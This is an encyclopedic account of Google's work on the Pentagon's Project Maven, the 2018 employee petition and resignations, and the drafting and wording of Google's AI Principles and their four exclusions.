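# The Project Maven protests at Google and the making of its 2018 AI Principles and review system

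## Project Maven and Google's contract, 2017 to early 2018

The United States Department of Defense began Project Maven in April 2017, at first to detect objects in drone video using machine learning. Google worked on it as a subcontractor from September 2017, but most of the company's employees learned of the work only in early 2018. Thousands of them then signed a petition against it, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would let the contract lapse, and on 7 June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles, which set out seven objectives for the company's AI and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. A new internal team began to review projects against the principles. Google removed the four exclusions in February 2025.

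Much of the dispute was about what Google had agreed to do for the Pentagon. The company described the work in much more modest terms publicly than its managers did among themselves.

### What the software was for

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, established Project Maven in a Department of Defense memo of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. He ordered the new team to speed up the work of watching drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), noting what was in it and passing the findings on. The team was to have data labelled, obtain algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. It started with six people, the defence analyst Gregory Allen wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December.

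The problem was that drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the programme, told The Verge that analysts sometimes watched as little as 4 percent of what the drones collected (*How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, 2026). Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran Maven from day to day, said at a conference in the summer of 2017 that he hoped software would let one analyst do two or three times as much work, according to the Pentagon news service's report *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

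In this technique, called object detection, a program marks the location of each thing it recognises in a still image and attaches a label, such as "car" or "building". To train the program, people label the objects in a large set of images by hand, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output comes close to their labels. Maven's staff and contractors had labelled 150,000 images by December 2017, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*.

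Cukor said that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects, chosen for the fight against ISIS. They included cars, buildings and people, but the full list was not made public, and The Intercept (2019) was still asking about it a year after the first press reports. The software flagged the objects it detected for a person to look at. Cukor told the conference that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon".

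Early results were mixed. A trade report that UAS Vision reposted in December 2017 described a trial in the Middle East with video from a small ScanEagle drone. The software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and about 80 percent after a little over a week and several updates. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts her finding that special operators at another early site, in Somalia, found the software useless at first and disconnected it. More than half of its detections there were wrong. Part of the trouble was that the program judged each frame of video separately, so it might find a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the marking on the analyst's screen flicker. The two sets of figures come from different places and perhaps from different ways of counting errors.

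### How Google came in

The Pentagon could not build this alone, and Cukor said openly that he needed commercial partners. Google was his first choice. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor had wanted DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, but got no reply. He then tried Google Brain, a research group inside Google, also without success. Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and software to other organisations, was looking for customers and took the work.

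According to Fortune (2018), the Maven contract was part of Google Cloud head Diane Greene's push to sell cloud services to the government, a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. Fei-Fei Li, her chief scientist for AI, wrote in an email to colleagues, "It's so exciting that we're close to getting MAVEN!" (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Google signed the 18-month contract in September 2017, so it was due to end in March 2019.

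Google worked on Project Maven as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in northern Virginia that was the Pentagon's prime contractor. The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) first reported this arrangement. As a result, federal procurement records do not mention Google, according to Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who spoke to Marketplace. Poulson considers such obscurity deliberate. Subcontracting is common in defence work and proves little about intent by itself, but Google also had terms that restricted publicity. Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, told colleagues in September 2017 that neither Google nor ECS could issue a press release without the other's consent, and that the Defense Department would say nothing about Google without Google's approval.

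The Intercept published part of the internal email chain containing Black's messages in *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). The article also drew on an internal timeline of the work. The emails and timeline are the best evidence of what Google was doing in the months before its involvement became public.

### Open-source tools and a visit to Beale

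Google first described the work publicly on 6 March 2018, in a statement to the technology site Gizmodo. In *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, Conger and Cameron quoted a spokesperson who called the work a pilot project to provide "open source TensorFlow APIs" for recognising objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is ..."

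TensorFlow is free software for building and training machine-learning programs. Google developed it, and anyone may download and change it. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that lets one program use another. By 2018, TensorFlow's users included Snapchat, Twitter and the defence arm of Airbus (Defense News, 2018). A reader of the statement could therefore conclude that the Pentagon was just another user of a free tool and that Google played only a small part.

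In October 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, visited Google's Advanced Solutions Lab and met 50 members of the team working on the project. The following week, on 27 October, a group from Google Cloud travelled to Beale Air Force Base in California, a hub for drone operations, to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the finished product and be its main testers from June 2018. Google's engineers kept working with the military on improvements, including to the user interface. They described the core technology as detection, classification and "(limited) tracking" of certain classes of objects, and were considering how to meet the customer's wish for "more challenging use-cases".

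Tracking goes further than labelling a car in a single frame, because it follows the car from one frame to the next and so can show where it came from and where it stopped. Quartz, summarising a second set of emails that Gizmodo obtained, reported that Google also pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let users click on a building to see everything associated with it, and monitor vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city. The emails do not establish that Google delivered such a tool, but the pitch fits what Cukor wanted from the company, which Manson describes as a kind of Google Earth for war.

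The claim about unclassified data may well have been accurate, but unclassified footage can still be restricted. Google needed real drone footage to train its models, and at the outset it lacked the government authorisation to hold material that sensitive in its cloud, according to the Gizmodo story as TOLOnews relayed it. Black reported in September that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's security certification, and called this "priceless", since the same certification would help the company win other government work.

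"Non-offensive uses only" is the weakest part of the statement. It is true in the narrow sense that the software released no weapon and a person reviewed what it flagged. But the analysts who did the reviewing worked for a military that was carrying out air strikes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, concluded from the public record that flagged people or objects would in some cases lead to missile strikes. Manson's later interviews support this conclusion. When she asked one person whether the project was meant to support strikes, they said that of course it was, and that the intelligence existed "to take out high-value targets". She also found that many of the officers involved wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm, which is close to Google's claim in a June 2018 blog post that saving lives was "the overarching intent".

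### What the contract was worth

Three figures circulated in 2018, and they measure different things.

The lowest figure given for the contract is $9 million. After the news broke, Greene told employees at a company meeting that the contract was "only" for that amount. It is unclear what the sum covered.

The second figure is $15 million, and it has a better source, since Black gave it to her own colleagues in September 2017, just after the deal closed. "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months," she wrote. Google's share was at least half of the total, and the rest presumably went to ECS Federal and other companies. Greene's figure is well below $15 million, and the published emails don't explain the gap.

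The third figure, $250 million a year, drew the most attention and is the easiest to misread. Black described the programme's expected growth with the words "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took this as Google's own forecast that its annual revenue would rise from $15 million to $250 million. Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) described it as a level to which the budget might grow. The wording suggests a budget, because "spend" is what a customer pays out and Black had just separated the deal's total value from Google's share. Later funding figures are consistent with this reading. Project Maven as a whole received $221 million in the 2020 fiscal year, and the Pentagon requested $250 million for 2021. Black most likely meant that the Pentagon expected to spend $250 million a year on Maven, with Google competing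 for part of it.

Even so, the sales team did not consider Maven a small job. Black called it "directly related" to a Pentagon memo about moving the department to the cloud, apparently a reference to JEDI, a cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. She described the competition for Maven as a five-month race among "AI heavyweights", and another manager noted that Amazon had been in the running. Greene's "only" was fair as a comparison with Google's total revenue, but employees could not learn from it why the company had wanted the contract.

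### The argument over disclosure

The September emails also show managers, who had no press plan, discussing whether to announce the deal. The contract was "red meat to the media", Li wrote, at a time when Elon Musk was talking about AI as a cause of a third world war. She worried about what would happen if reporters took up the idea that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Google Cloud had spent 2017 presenting itself as "democratizing" AI, and she and Greene had been discussing "Humanistic AI" for business customers. She urged her colleagues to be "super careful" with those images.

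The published lines from Li concern how others would see the work. They do not show whether she also had doubts about the work itself, but her pleasure at the prospect of winning the contract suggests that any doubts she had in September 2017 were not strong.

Black saw the same risk but concluded the opposite, that Google should release the news on its own terms. She warned that Google's role "will eventually get out", perhaps through a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public ask for government records. She also believed that the attention might even do the company good. The group agreed that Google should set the "narrative" as quickly as possible, but the company then announced nothing for almost six months.

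### The news gets out

*Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that several senior engineers were taking concerns about Maven to management before most of their colleagues had heard of it. The wider workforce found out in late February 2018, when an employee wrote about the project, without permission, on Google's internal social network. An excerpt from the New York Times Magazine on the AI Now Institute's website credits an internal blog post by Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer and long-standing activist at the company, with drawing attention to the project. News of it also spread on an internal mailing list. Some employees were outraged that Google would help with drone surveillance at all, while others thought the project raised questions about machine learning that the company had not yet answered.

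Reporters learned of the discussion within about a week, and Conger and Cameron published their story on 6 March. The Pentagon refused to explain Google's role and said that it did not comment on the names of Maven's contractors, much as Black had promised. Google, whose engineers had by then been working on Maven for about five months, confirmed the work to Gizmodo and, on the same day, to Fortune (2018). In its statement to Gizmodo, the company conceded that military use of machine learning "naturally raises valid concerns" and said that it was still developing "policies and safeguards" for such use.

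## The employee protest and the decision not to renew, February to June 2018

A protest organiser, interviewed by the writer Ben Tarnoff under the pseudonym Kim, said dissent inside Google began in September 2017, just after the company signed the contract. By January at least a dozen teams knew of the work. According to Kim, employees from Google Cloud, Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere raised concerns with Diane Greene and through official channels, where human resources and ethics compliance staff dismissed their concerns.

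### The Group of Nine

In early 2018 several influential engineers in the cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature. Admiring colleagues called them the "Group of Nine".

An air gap is the physical separation of a customer's computers from other networks. Commercial cloud companies usually store many customers' data on shared machines, but an air gap gives one customer its own hardware. In BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), Michael Carter of the cybersecurity firm Coalfire said national security agencies want air gaps so that they know exactly which rack holds their data and can wipe it if they have to. Jim Reavis, who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, thought the comfort was partly "psychological" and questioned whether the separation made data safer.

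Google needed the air gap to compete, whatever its technical merits. Amazon and Microsoft already held the "High" certificate under FedRAMP, the federal security standards for cloud services, and ran separate government clouds that relied critically on the air gap. Google had only the "Moderate" certificate, which was enough for almost 80 percent of government cloud contracts but not for the most sensitive ones. This put Google at a disadvantage for parts of JEDI.

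The engineers were not convinced that Google should help the government wage war. Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, listened to their objections and said that the air gap feature would be postponed, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another source said that the group had reduced its scope. Neither source described a cancellation, and Bloomberg could not determine whether Google still planned to build the feature. The air gap was not very difficult to build, so the company could have given the job to other engineers.

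Current and former employees told Bloomberg that this refusal was a catalyst for the larger protests. They spoke anonymously, after Google had decided to give up Maven, and Kim's account of the campaign leaves the group out, so the group's influence is hard to judge.

### The petition

Employees posted about Maven on the internal social network in late February. Greene replied that the project was strictly non-offensive, and many people challenged her in the comments. Encouraged by those comments, the employees behind the post helped write an open letter to Sundar Pichai. About a hundred people signed it on the first night and a thousand within a day, by Kim's count.

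That same day Google held a company-wide meeting. A woman who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice employees had besides the question-and-answer session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered that being able to ask the question was the voice she had, and that very few companies would allow it. Kim thought this was true, but said almost everyone who heard the answer found it out of touch. Another five or six hundred people signed that day, and a thousand more the next.

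The signatories demanded that Google cancel Maven immediately and "draft, publicize, and enforce" a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The second demand was much broader, since it covered every future contract. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces both demands.

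Much of the signatories' argument was about Google's own interests. They wrote that the work would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", and that the company was already struggling to keep the public's trust as people grew afraid of biased and weaponised AI. On moral grounds, they argued that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties. This was a direct reply to the company's public promise that a military analyst would review each flagged image, which left the consequences to somebody else. They also considered it unacceptable to help with military surveillance that had "potentially lethal outcomes".

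More than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by 4 April, when Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) made it public in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The count was nearly 4,000 by mid-May and over 4,600 by early June. Some later accounts wrongly date the 4,000 figure to April. Bloomberg put 4,000 signatures at roughly 5 percent of full-time staff, but one employee told its reporter Bergen that the petition was among the largest in the company's history.

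The signatories also had an announcement list, through which small groups kept up the pressure. One group submitted questions about Maven to every company-wide meeting and got colleagues to vote them up. Another joked about it every day on Memegen, Google's internal meme generator. Kim said managers began using the memes to measure how much employees were talking about the project.

### The resignations

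In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. By 7 June the number was at least 13, according to *Google Bars Uses of Its Artificial Intelligence Tech in Weapons*, a Reuters report on Gadgets 360. Tarnoff gives the number as "dozens" in the introduction to the interview with Kim, but no other report supports this.

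Many of the employees who resigned wrote down their reasons in a shared internal document. Some believed that people rather than algorithms should do potentially lethal work, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. But they complained about management at least as much as about drones. They said executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections. One told Gizmodo that the ethical questions "should have been addressed before we entered this contract". Another asked, "If I can't recommend people join here, then why am I still here?" Google's sponsorship of the Conservative Political Action Conference and its troubles over diversity also played a part.

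Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who joined Google in 2011 and left in April, gave similar reasons under his own name. He told Bloomberg that Google had not communicated clearly about the contract or about how the military was using its software. In earlier years, he said, "it felt like you were really listened to". Laura Nolan, who also resigned over Maven, later said in an interview that people working on a general-purpose technology do not necessarily expect to find themselves at a defence contractor (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

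### The academics' letter

Outside support came first from the Tech Workers Coalition, which started a petition in April asking Google, IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work. Support from universities followed. In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, published its *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, written by Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman. Asaro wrote in *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped* that more than 700 researchers had signed by the middle of the month. Castelino (2018) later put the number above 1,000 in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*.

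The academics asked Google to end the Maven contract, to keep its technology and its users' personal data out of military operations, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. They explained more fully than the employees what might go wrong. Their letter, which Casilli (2018) reposted in full in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*, contains two main arguments.

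The academics' first argument concerned air strikes that the United States was already carrying out. In a "signature strike", the military attacks people because their behaviour, seen from above, resembles that of militants, without necessarily knowing who they are. The academics wrote that more accurate image analysis could not fix this, because the problem was the rules for choosing targets and the lack of public accountability. Second, they predicted that commanders would be tempted to reduce human review, and eventually drop it, as they came to trust the software. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones.

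They also worried that Google might combine its user data with military surveillance. They presented this only as a possibility, and nothing in the published emails about Maven suggests that Google was doing it. Kim believed the letter had a "massive effect" inside the company. One signatory was Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page's doctoral work at Stanford, and Kim thought it put particular pressure on Fei-Fei Li, who was also a Stanford professor.

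### Google's defence of the work

Greene argued that Google's work for the government was nothing new. In a March interview with Bloomberg, she called the company's share of Maven a "tiny piece" and gave the example of scanning drone footage for landmines, "saving lives kind of things". Google said that the software did not identify targets or make decisions about attacks. In April a spokesperson added that it was meant to spare people "highly tedious work". The work was tedious, but the landmine example was selective, because the Pentagon's list included cars, buildings and people.

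If the tools were open-source, as Google said, the military could keep using them for free after the company withdrew. The academics replied that Google was also supplying engineering expertise. Kraus writes that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended in 2019, with another company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor, according to an email from the executive Kent Walker that The Intercept (2019) described. Later events therefore give some support to both sides, because the Pentagon kept the software after Google withdrew, but the software was of little use without engineers to maintain it.

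Greene mentioned saving lives only briefly, but the claim deserves more attention. An analyst who misses less of the footage is more likely to notice civilians near a target. Paul Scharre, a former Defense Department official who had worked on emerging technologies, told VOA that Maven was "clearly not a weapons technology" and that a better understanding of the battlefield was "only good" for anyone worried about civilian casualties. One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul. The military had carried out that strike without Maven, and the team member argued that AI on the drone's video feed would have prevented it.

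Nobody can test that claim. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract said that people who promise to save lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks that is easy to explain for a single strike, where software might spot a person the analysts had missed. The total effect is much less certain, because commanders who can find targets faster may order more strikes. As far as the reporting shows, Google's executives never addressed that possibility.

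Another argument was that a less scrupulous rival would take the job if Google did not. An employee who heard this argument told Bergen it was "terrible". The forecast was sound, though. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* reports that more than a dozen large defence firms offered to take over after Google withdrew. Kim answered the argument by saying that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others to refuse as well.

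Greene and others hosted several sessions with speakers for and against Maven. An attendee told Gizmodo that the speakers stressed the difficulty of writing policy on the ethics of machine learning. Kim described three two-hour meetings, one each for the American, European and Asian offices, which any employee could join. They began with small-group discussions, and executives took questions in the second hour. The executives kept saying "Ethics is hard", and they would not stop the business while they worked out what was acceptable.

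Kim said that the executives hoped some employees would defend the project at these meetings, but that none did. The project did have supporters. Some spoke at the staged debates, and Kim acknowledged that some colleagues did not want Google to cancel it. Reporters quoted few of them, and nobody counted them. The 95 percent of staff who did not sign the petition cannot all be assumed to have supported the project, because many may have had no view or been unwilling to put their names to one.

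By then many employees doubted what executives told them. Fortune (2018) reported that in April Greene told a staff meeting she was sorry Google had signed the Maven contract before it had ethical principles, and promised no similar work until it did. Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) made the promise public, and in it a defence official also described Maven as a "pathfinder" for further projects. Kim said managers had presented Maven to staff as a one-off. On 8 June Greene admitted in an internal email that her $9 million figure for the contract was wrong. She said she had delayed correcting it because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle".

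### The announcement of 1 June

On Friday 1 June, at the weekly Google Cloud meeting called the "Weather Report", Greene said Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Kim was astonished, because after months without visible progress some of the campaigners had begun to lose heart. But the petition had asked for immediate cancellation, and Google would keep working on Maven for another nine months. Kim wanted the company to stop at once and say it had made a mistake.

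Greene gave differing explanations for the decision. She reminded staff that this had always been an 18-month contract, implying that it was simply ending on schedule, though her own sales team had hoped it would lead to much more. Three people at the meeting told Gizmodo that she also said the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today. Boing Boing quoted Gizmodo's report in *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Greene added that Google had made the original decision when it was pursuing military work more aggressively. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that the company was "hoping to head off a rebellion".

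Google also had commercial reasons not to renew the contract. Maven brought in very little for a company with revenue of $110 billion in 2017, while many of Google's top AI researchers, whom it could not easily replace, feared that the contract was a first step towards lethal uses of their work. Some of the business staff also worried that the protests would hurt Google's chances of winning other defence contracts, according to a New York Times report carried by the Bend Bulletin, *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018). Google was a long shot for the big cloud deals anyway, and a senior defence official had already described its internal ambivalence as "baggage" (BNN Bloomberg, 2018).

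Google had not given up on other military AI contracts. The Intercept (2018) reported on the day of the announcement that the company had made no commitment to forgo them, and in May Google representatives had been handing out pitch sheets at a special operations conference in Florida. On 7 June, a Google official gave Reuters an ethical reason for the decision, saying that Maven came too close to weaponry and that the company would not have joined under its new principles. But the official was speaking a week after the decision and had an interest in making a retreat look principled. Greene's remarks are better evidence, and they suggest that the protest and the bad publicity were the main causes.

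### Criticism from Washington

Representative Pete King, a New York Republican, called the decision "a defeat for US national security". On 20 June four Republican members of Congress and one Democrat wrote to Pichai, mainly about Google's partnership with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. They also said that Maven made targeting more accurate, "not least to reduce civilian casualties", and accused Google of being more willing to support the Chinese Communist Party than the American military (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2018).

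Robert Work, who had set up Maven and since left the Pentagon, made the fullest case against the protesters at a conference on 26 June. He said Maven was "supposed to be the least objectionable" way to start using AI, because three seven-person teams working constantly could get through only about 15 percent of the video. He accused the employees of creating a "moral hazard", meaning that they kept their own consciences clear while others bore the risk. He granted that the work might one day help take lives, but asked, what if it saved 500 Americans or 500 allies? He also complained that the same employees did not object to Google's AI research centre in China, whose work he said the Chinese military was bound to use. He inferred this from China's policy of sharing civilian research with its armed forces, and Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says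 Work* (2018) quotes no example from him of it happening.

Heather Roff, a Cambridge University researcher who spoke later that day, objected to counting lives saved because the count leaves out a technology's later and less direct effects. Work's figure of 500 was hypothetical.

The mood inside the Pentagon was worse than officials admitted in public. About 50 of them received a memo on 28 June that read, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." Chris Lynch, who ran the department's Defense Digital Service, argued that AI would be used in warfare whatever Google did. Without the best engineers, he said, the military would pay "somebody who is far less capable" for a worse product, and people might die because of its mistakes. His objection is more serious than the one about less scrupulous rivals, because it implies that Google's absence would cause harm.

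The protesters replied mostly by talking about their own part in the work. A former Google employee told the Center for Public Integrity that engineers "have to build the things" and feel "morally complicit" in what they disagree with. Someone who holds that view can accept Lynch's prediction and still refuse to do the work. Kim also rejected the assumption that Google's first duty was to American security. Kim said that many of the campaign's supporters came from parts of the world where the American military had been extremely destructive, and that a New York Times opinion piece in May urging Google to continue for the sake of national security was poorly received even by colleagues who did not want the contract cancelled.

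## The AI Principles of June 2018 and the removal of the exclusions in 2025

### Who wrote the text, and when

A committee of nine employees drafted the AI Principles, according to an internal email described in a Reuters report published by Gadgets 360. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, discussed the guidelines with Pichai and other senior managers, according to 9to5Google's *Google's AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018).

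Google's accounts date the start of work on the Principles to 2017, before most employees had heard of Maven. Jen Gennai, who later founded the team that applied the Principles, co-authored them that year with a multidisciplinary group of experts, according to Google's staff biography *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) gives the same year for the start of an "ethical charter" that became the Principles. On the day Google published the Principles, Diane Greene wrote on the Google Cloud blog that the company had seen the need for principles "at the start of considering the contract", which it signed in September 2017.

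Reporters heard a different account in 2018. In mid-May Bergen wrote that the internal backlash had prompted Pichai to act, and that he and his lieutenants were drafting ethical principles. Any principles that existed in 2017 were clearly not ready for use, since Greene apologised to staff in April 2018 for signing the Maven contract without any. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) reported that managers had promised employees an update within a few weeks, but that no policy had appeared by mid-May.

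These accounts are compatible if a small group began work in 2017 and made slow progress until the protest. Google mentioned the early start only after the protest, when it had a reason to present the Principles as its own idea. Still, Google had been running a programme on fairness in machine learning since 2016, so an early charter is plausible. The protest probably did not cause Google to start writing the Principles, but it very likely sped up their release, which came six days after Greene announced the end of the Maven work.

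The protest's influence on the content of the principles is harder to judge without a 2017 draft to compare. The objectives on fairness, privacy and safety match research Google was already doing. The weapons exclusion and the passage on military work address the Maven dispute so directly that the protest most likely shaped them. But the protesters also had allies at the top of the company. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told an audience in May 2018 that he had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind had signed a similar letter to the United Nations in 2017.

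### The seven objectives

Pichai published the Principles in a post on Google's blog and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Google would assess AI applications against seven objectives. The first six commit the company to the following:

1. "Be socially beneficial." Google will consider a broad range of social and economic factors and go ahead where it believes that the likely benefits "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks. It will also respect the cultural, social and legal norms of the countries where it operates.
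2. "Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias." Google will try to avoid unjust effects on people, especially effects connected with characteristics such as race, gender, income or political belief. It concedes that telling fair from unfair bias is not always simple.
3. "Be built and tested for safety." Google will follow best practice in AI safety research, test some systems in constrained environments and monitor them after release.
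4. "Be accountable to people." People will have ways to give feedback, get explanations and appeal, and humans will direct and control the technology.
5. "Incorporate privacy design principles." Google will give people notice and a chance to consent, and will favour designs with privacy safeguards.
6. "Uphold high standards of scientific excellence." Google will work with researchers in other fields and share what it learns through publications and teaching materials.

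Most of these promises let Google decide how much effort to make. The words "appropriate" and "appropriately" occur five times in the objectives on safety, accountability and privacy alone. *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (BloombergQuint, 2018) praised the promise of feedback and explanations but found it unclear what feedback Google would consider appropriate. The objective on social benefit sets the firmest test, since a project's benefits must substantially exceed its risks, but Google makes that estimate too.

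The seventh objective, "Be made available for uses that accord with these principles", deals with customers. Google acknowledged that many technologies have multiple uses and promised to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications". When it develops or releases a technology, it will evaluate the likely uses by four factors:

- Primary purpose and use: what the technology is mainly for and how people are likely to use it, including how close it is to a harmful use and how easily someone could adapt it to one.
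- Nature and uniqueness: whether Google is offering something unique or something that others can get elsewhere.
- Scale: whether the use will have a significant impact.
- Nature of Google's involvement: whether Google is supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or building a custom product.

Google did not explain how to weigh these factors against one another. They most naturally imply that Google's responsibility grows as the technology becomes rarer, more consequential and more tailored to one customer's needs.

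The promise to "work to limit" abuse is weakly worded. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, relayed CNBC's observation that earlier Google guidelines had been more explicit, and Google's reported explanation that it could not control every use of its technology. That explanation is partly reasonable. A Google official admitted to Reuters that private use of free tools such as TensorFlow would make enforcement difficult. But Pichai reserved the right to block applications that broke the rules, which is practical when customers run their software on Google's cloud.

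### The four exclusions

Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", Pichai listed four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI. Only the weapons exclusion comes close to an unconditional ban.

The list opens with "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." The next sentence allows Google to proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, and if it adds suitable safety constraints. This is nearly the same test as in the objective on social benefit, so the exclusion adds very little to that objective.

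The weapons exclusion covers weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injury. Kelleher took "principal purpose" to limit the word "weapons" as well, and found it unclear which weapons Google meant. The grammar allows that reading, but Pichai wrote that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons", which suggests he meant to exclude all weapons and to apply the test of purpose only to other technologies. Among those, a product with several uses falls outside the exclusion if injury is a secondary one. "Implementation" presumably covers products that have a harmless design but that a customer uses mainly to hurt people. "Directly" leaves out more distant contributions, but Google did not define how distant they had to be.

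The surveillance exclusion covered technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", but Google did not name the norms. Peter Asaro of ICRAC told Gizmodo that states dispute the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance. In *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018), EFF asked Google to adopt the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a set of human-rights standards for state surveillance. EFF feared that Google might otherwise take its norms from the prevailing practice of governments, many of which spy on the citizens of almost every other country. Under that standard, the exclusion would rule out hardly any surveillance work.

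The last exclusion covers technologies whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It has the same difficulty, because governments and lawyers have not settled how many of these principles apply to AI. It also concerns only a technology's purpose, so it would not cover a system built for a lawful purpose, even if that system regularly led to abuses. The test for overall harm might still apply.

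After the exclusions, Pichai listed military and government work that Google would continue: cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He wrote that the company would "actively look for more ways" to help. Greene added productivity tools and other cloud services in her own post. Neither said whether Google could still bid for JEDI.

### Would the text have ruled out Maven?

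Google's original work on Maven is a good test of the weapons exclusion because the facts are fairly well known. The software was not a weapon, and its immediate function was to find and label objects in drone video for an analyst to review. If Google's reviewers had defined its principal purpose by that function, they would have approved it.

They could also have defined the purpose as what the customer wanted, help in the campaign against ISIS. The question would then be whether finding a person who later dies in an air strike "directly" facilitates the injury. An analyst and a commander both make decisions between the detection and the strike. The wording does not settle whether those decisions break the connection, so someone who thinks they do would approve the contract, while someone who thinks locating a target is an essential part of attacking it would refuse.

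The four factors give a clearer answer, mostly against the contract:

- On purpose and use, software that picks out people and vehicles from a drone is very easy to adapt to targeting.
- Uniqueness counts in Google's favour, since TensorFlow was free and other firms were ready to take over the work.
- The scale was small at first, but the Pentagon meant the programme to grow and the possible effects included deaths.
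- Google's involvement went well beyond general-purpose tools. Its engineers trained models for the military's classes of objects and helped to improve the interface. The employees' petition, which IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018) reprinted, described the result as a "customised AI surveillance engine".

A reviewer who took the factors seriously would probably have rejected Maven. But the objective that lists them commits Google only to "work to limit" harmful uses, so a reviewer who wanted the contract could have proposed safeguards and approved it.

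The unnamed official who told Reuters that Google would not have joined Maven under the Principles was more certain. The official's reason was that the work came too close to weaponry. That reason is much nearer to the factor about how closely a technology relates to a harmful use than to the test in the weapons exclusion, which concerns principal purpose and direct facilitation. The official's conclusion is therefore a fair application of the whole document, but a reader could not have derived it from the exclusion alone. Several employees told Gizmodo that they could not tell whether the text would prohibit another contract like Maven.

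Google was also still carrying out the contract. Writing for Amnesty International, Abdul Rahim (2018) argued in *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google's new principles* that if Maven contravened the Principles, Google had no excuse for not cancelling it at once, and if it did not, the Principles had "fundamental loopholes". Greene said that "Google Cloud honors its contracts" and that the company would finish the work in a way consistent with the Principles. Google expected to discuss with the Pentagon how to do that, according to *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* (CBS News, 2018), an Associated Press report. Pichai's list of exclusions contains no exception for existing contracts. Google might have been able to narrow the remaining work until it complied, but Greene did not explain what would change.

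### The petition and the Principles compared

The petition had ended with two numbered demands, which South Asia Citizens Wire (2018) reproduced. Google met parts of both.

| What the employees demanded | What Google did |
|---|---|
| Cancel Maven immediately | Let the contract run to March 2019 and ruled out follow-on work |
| Draft and publicise a policy | Published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018 |
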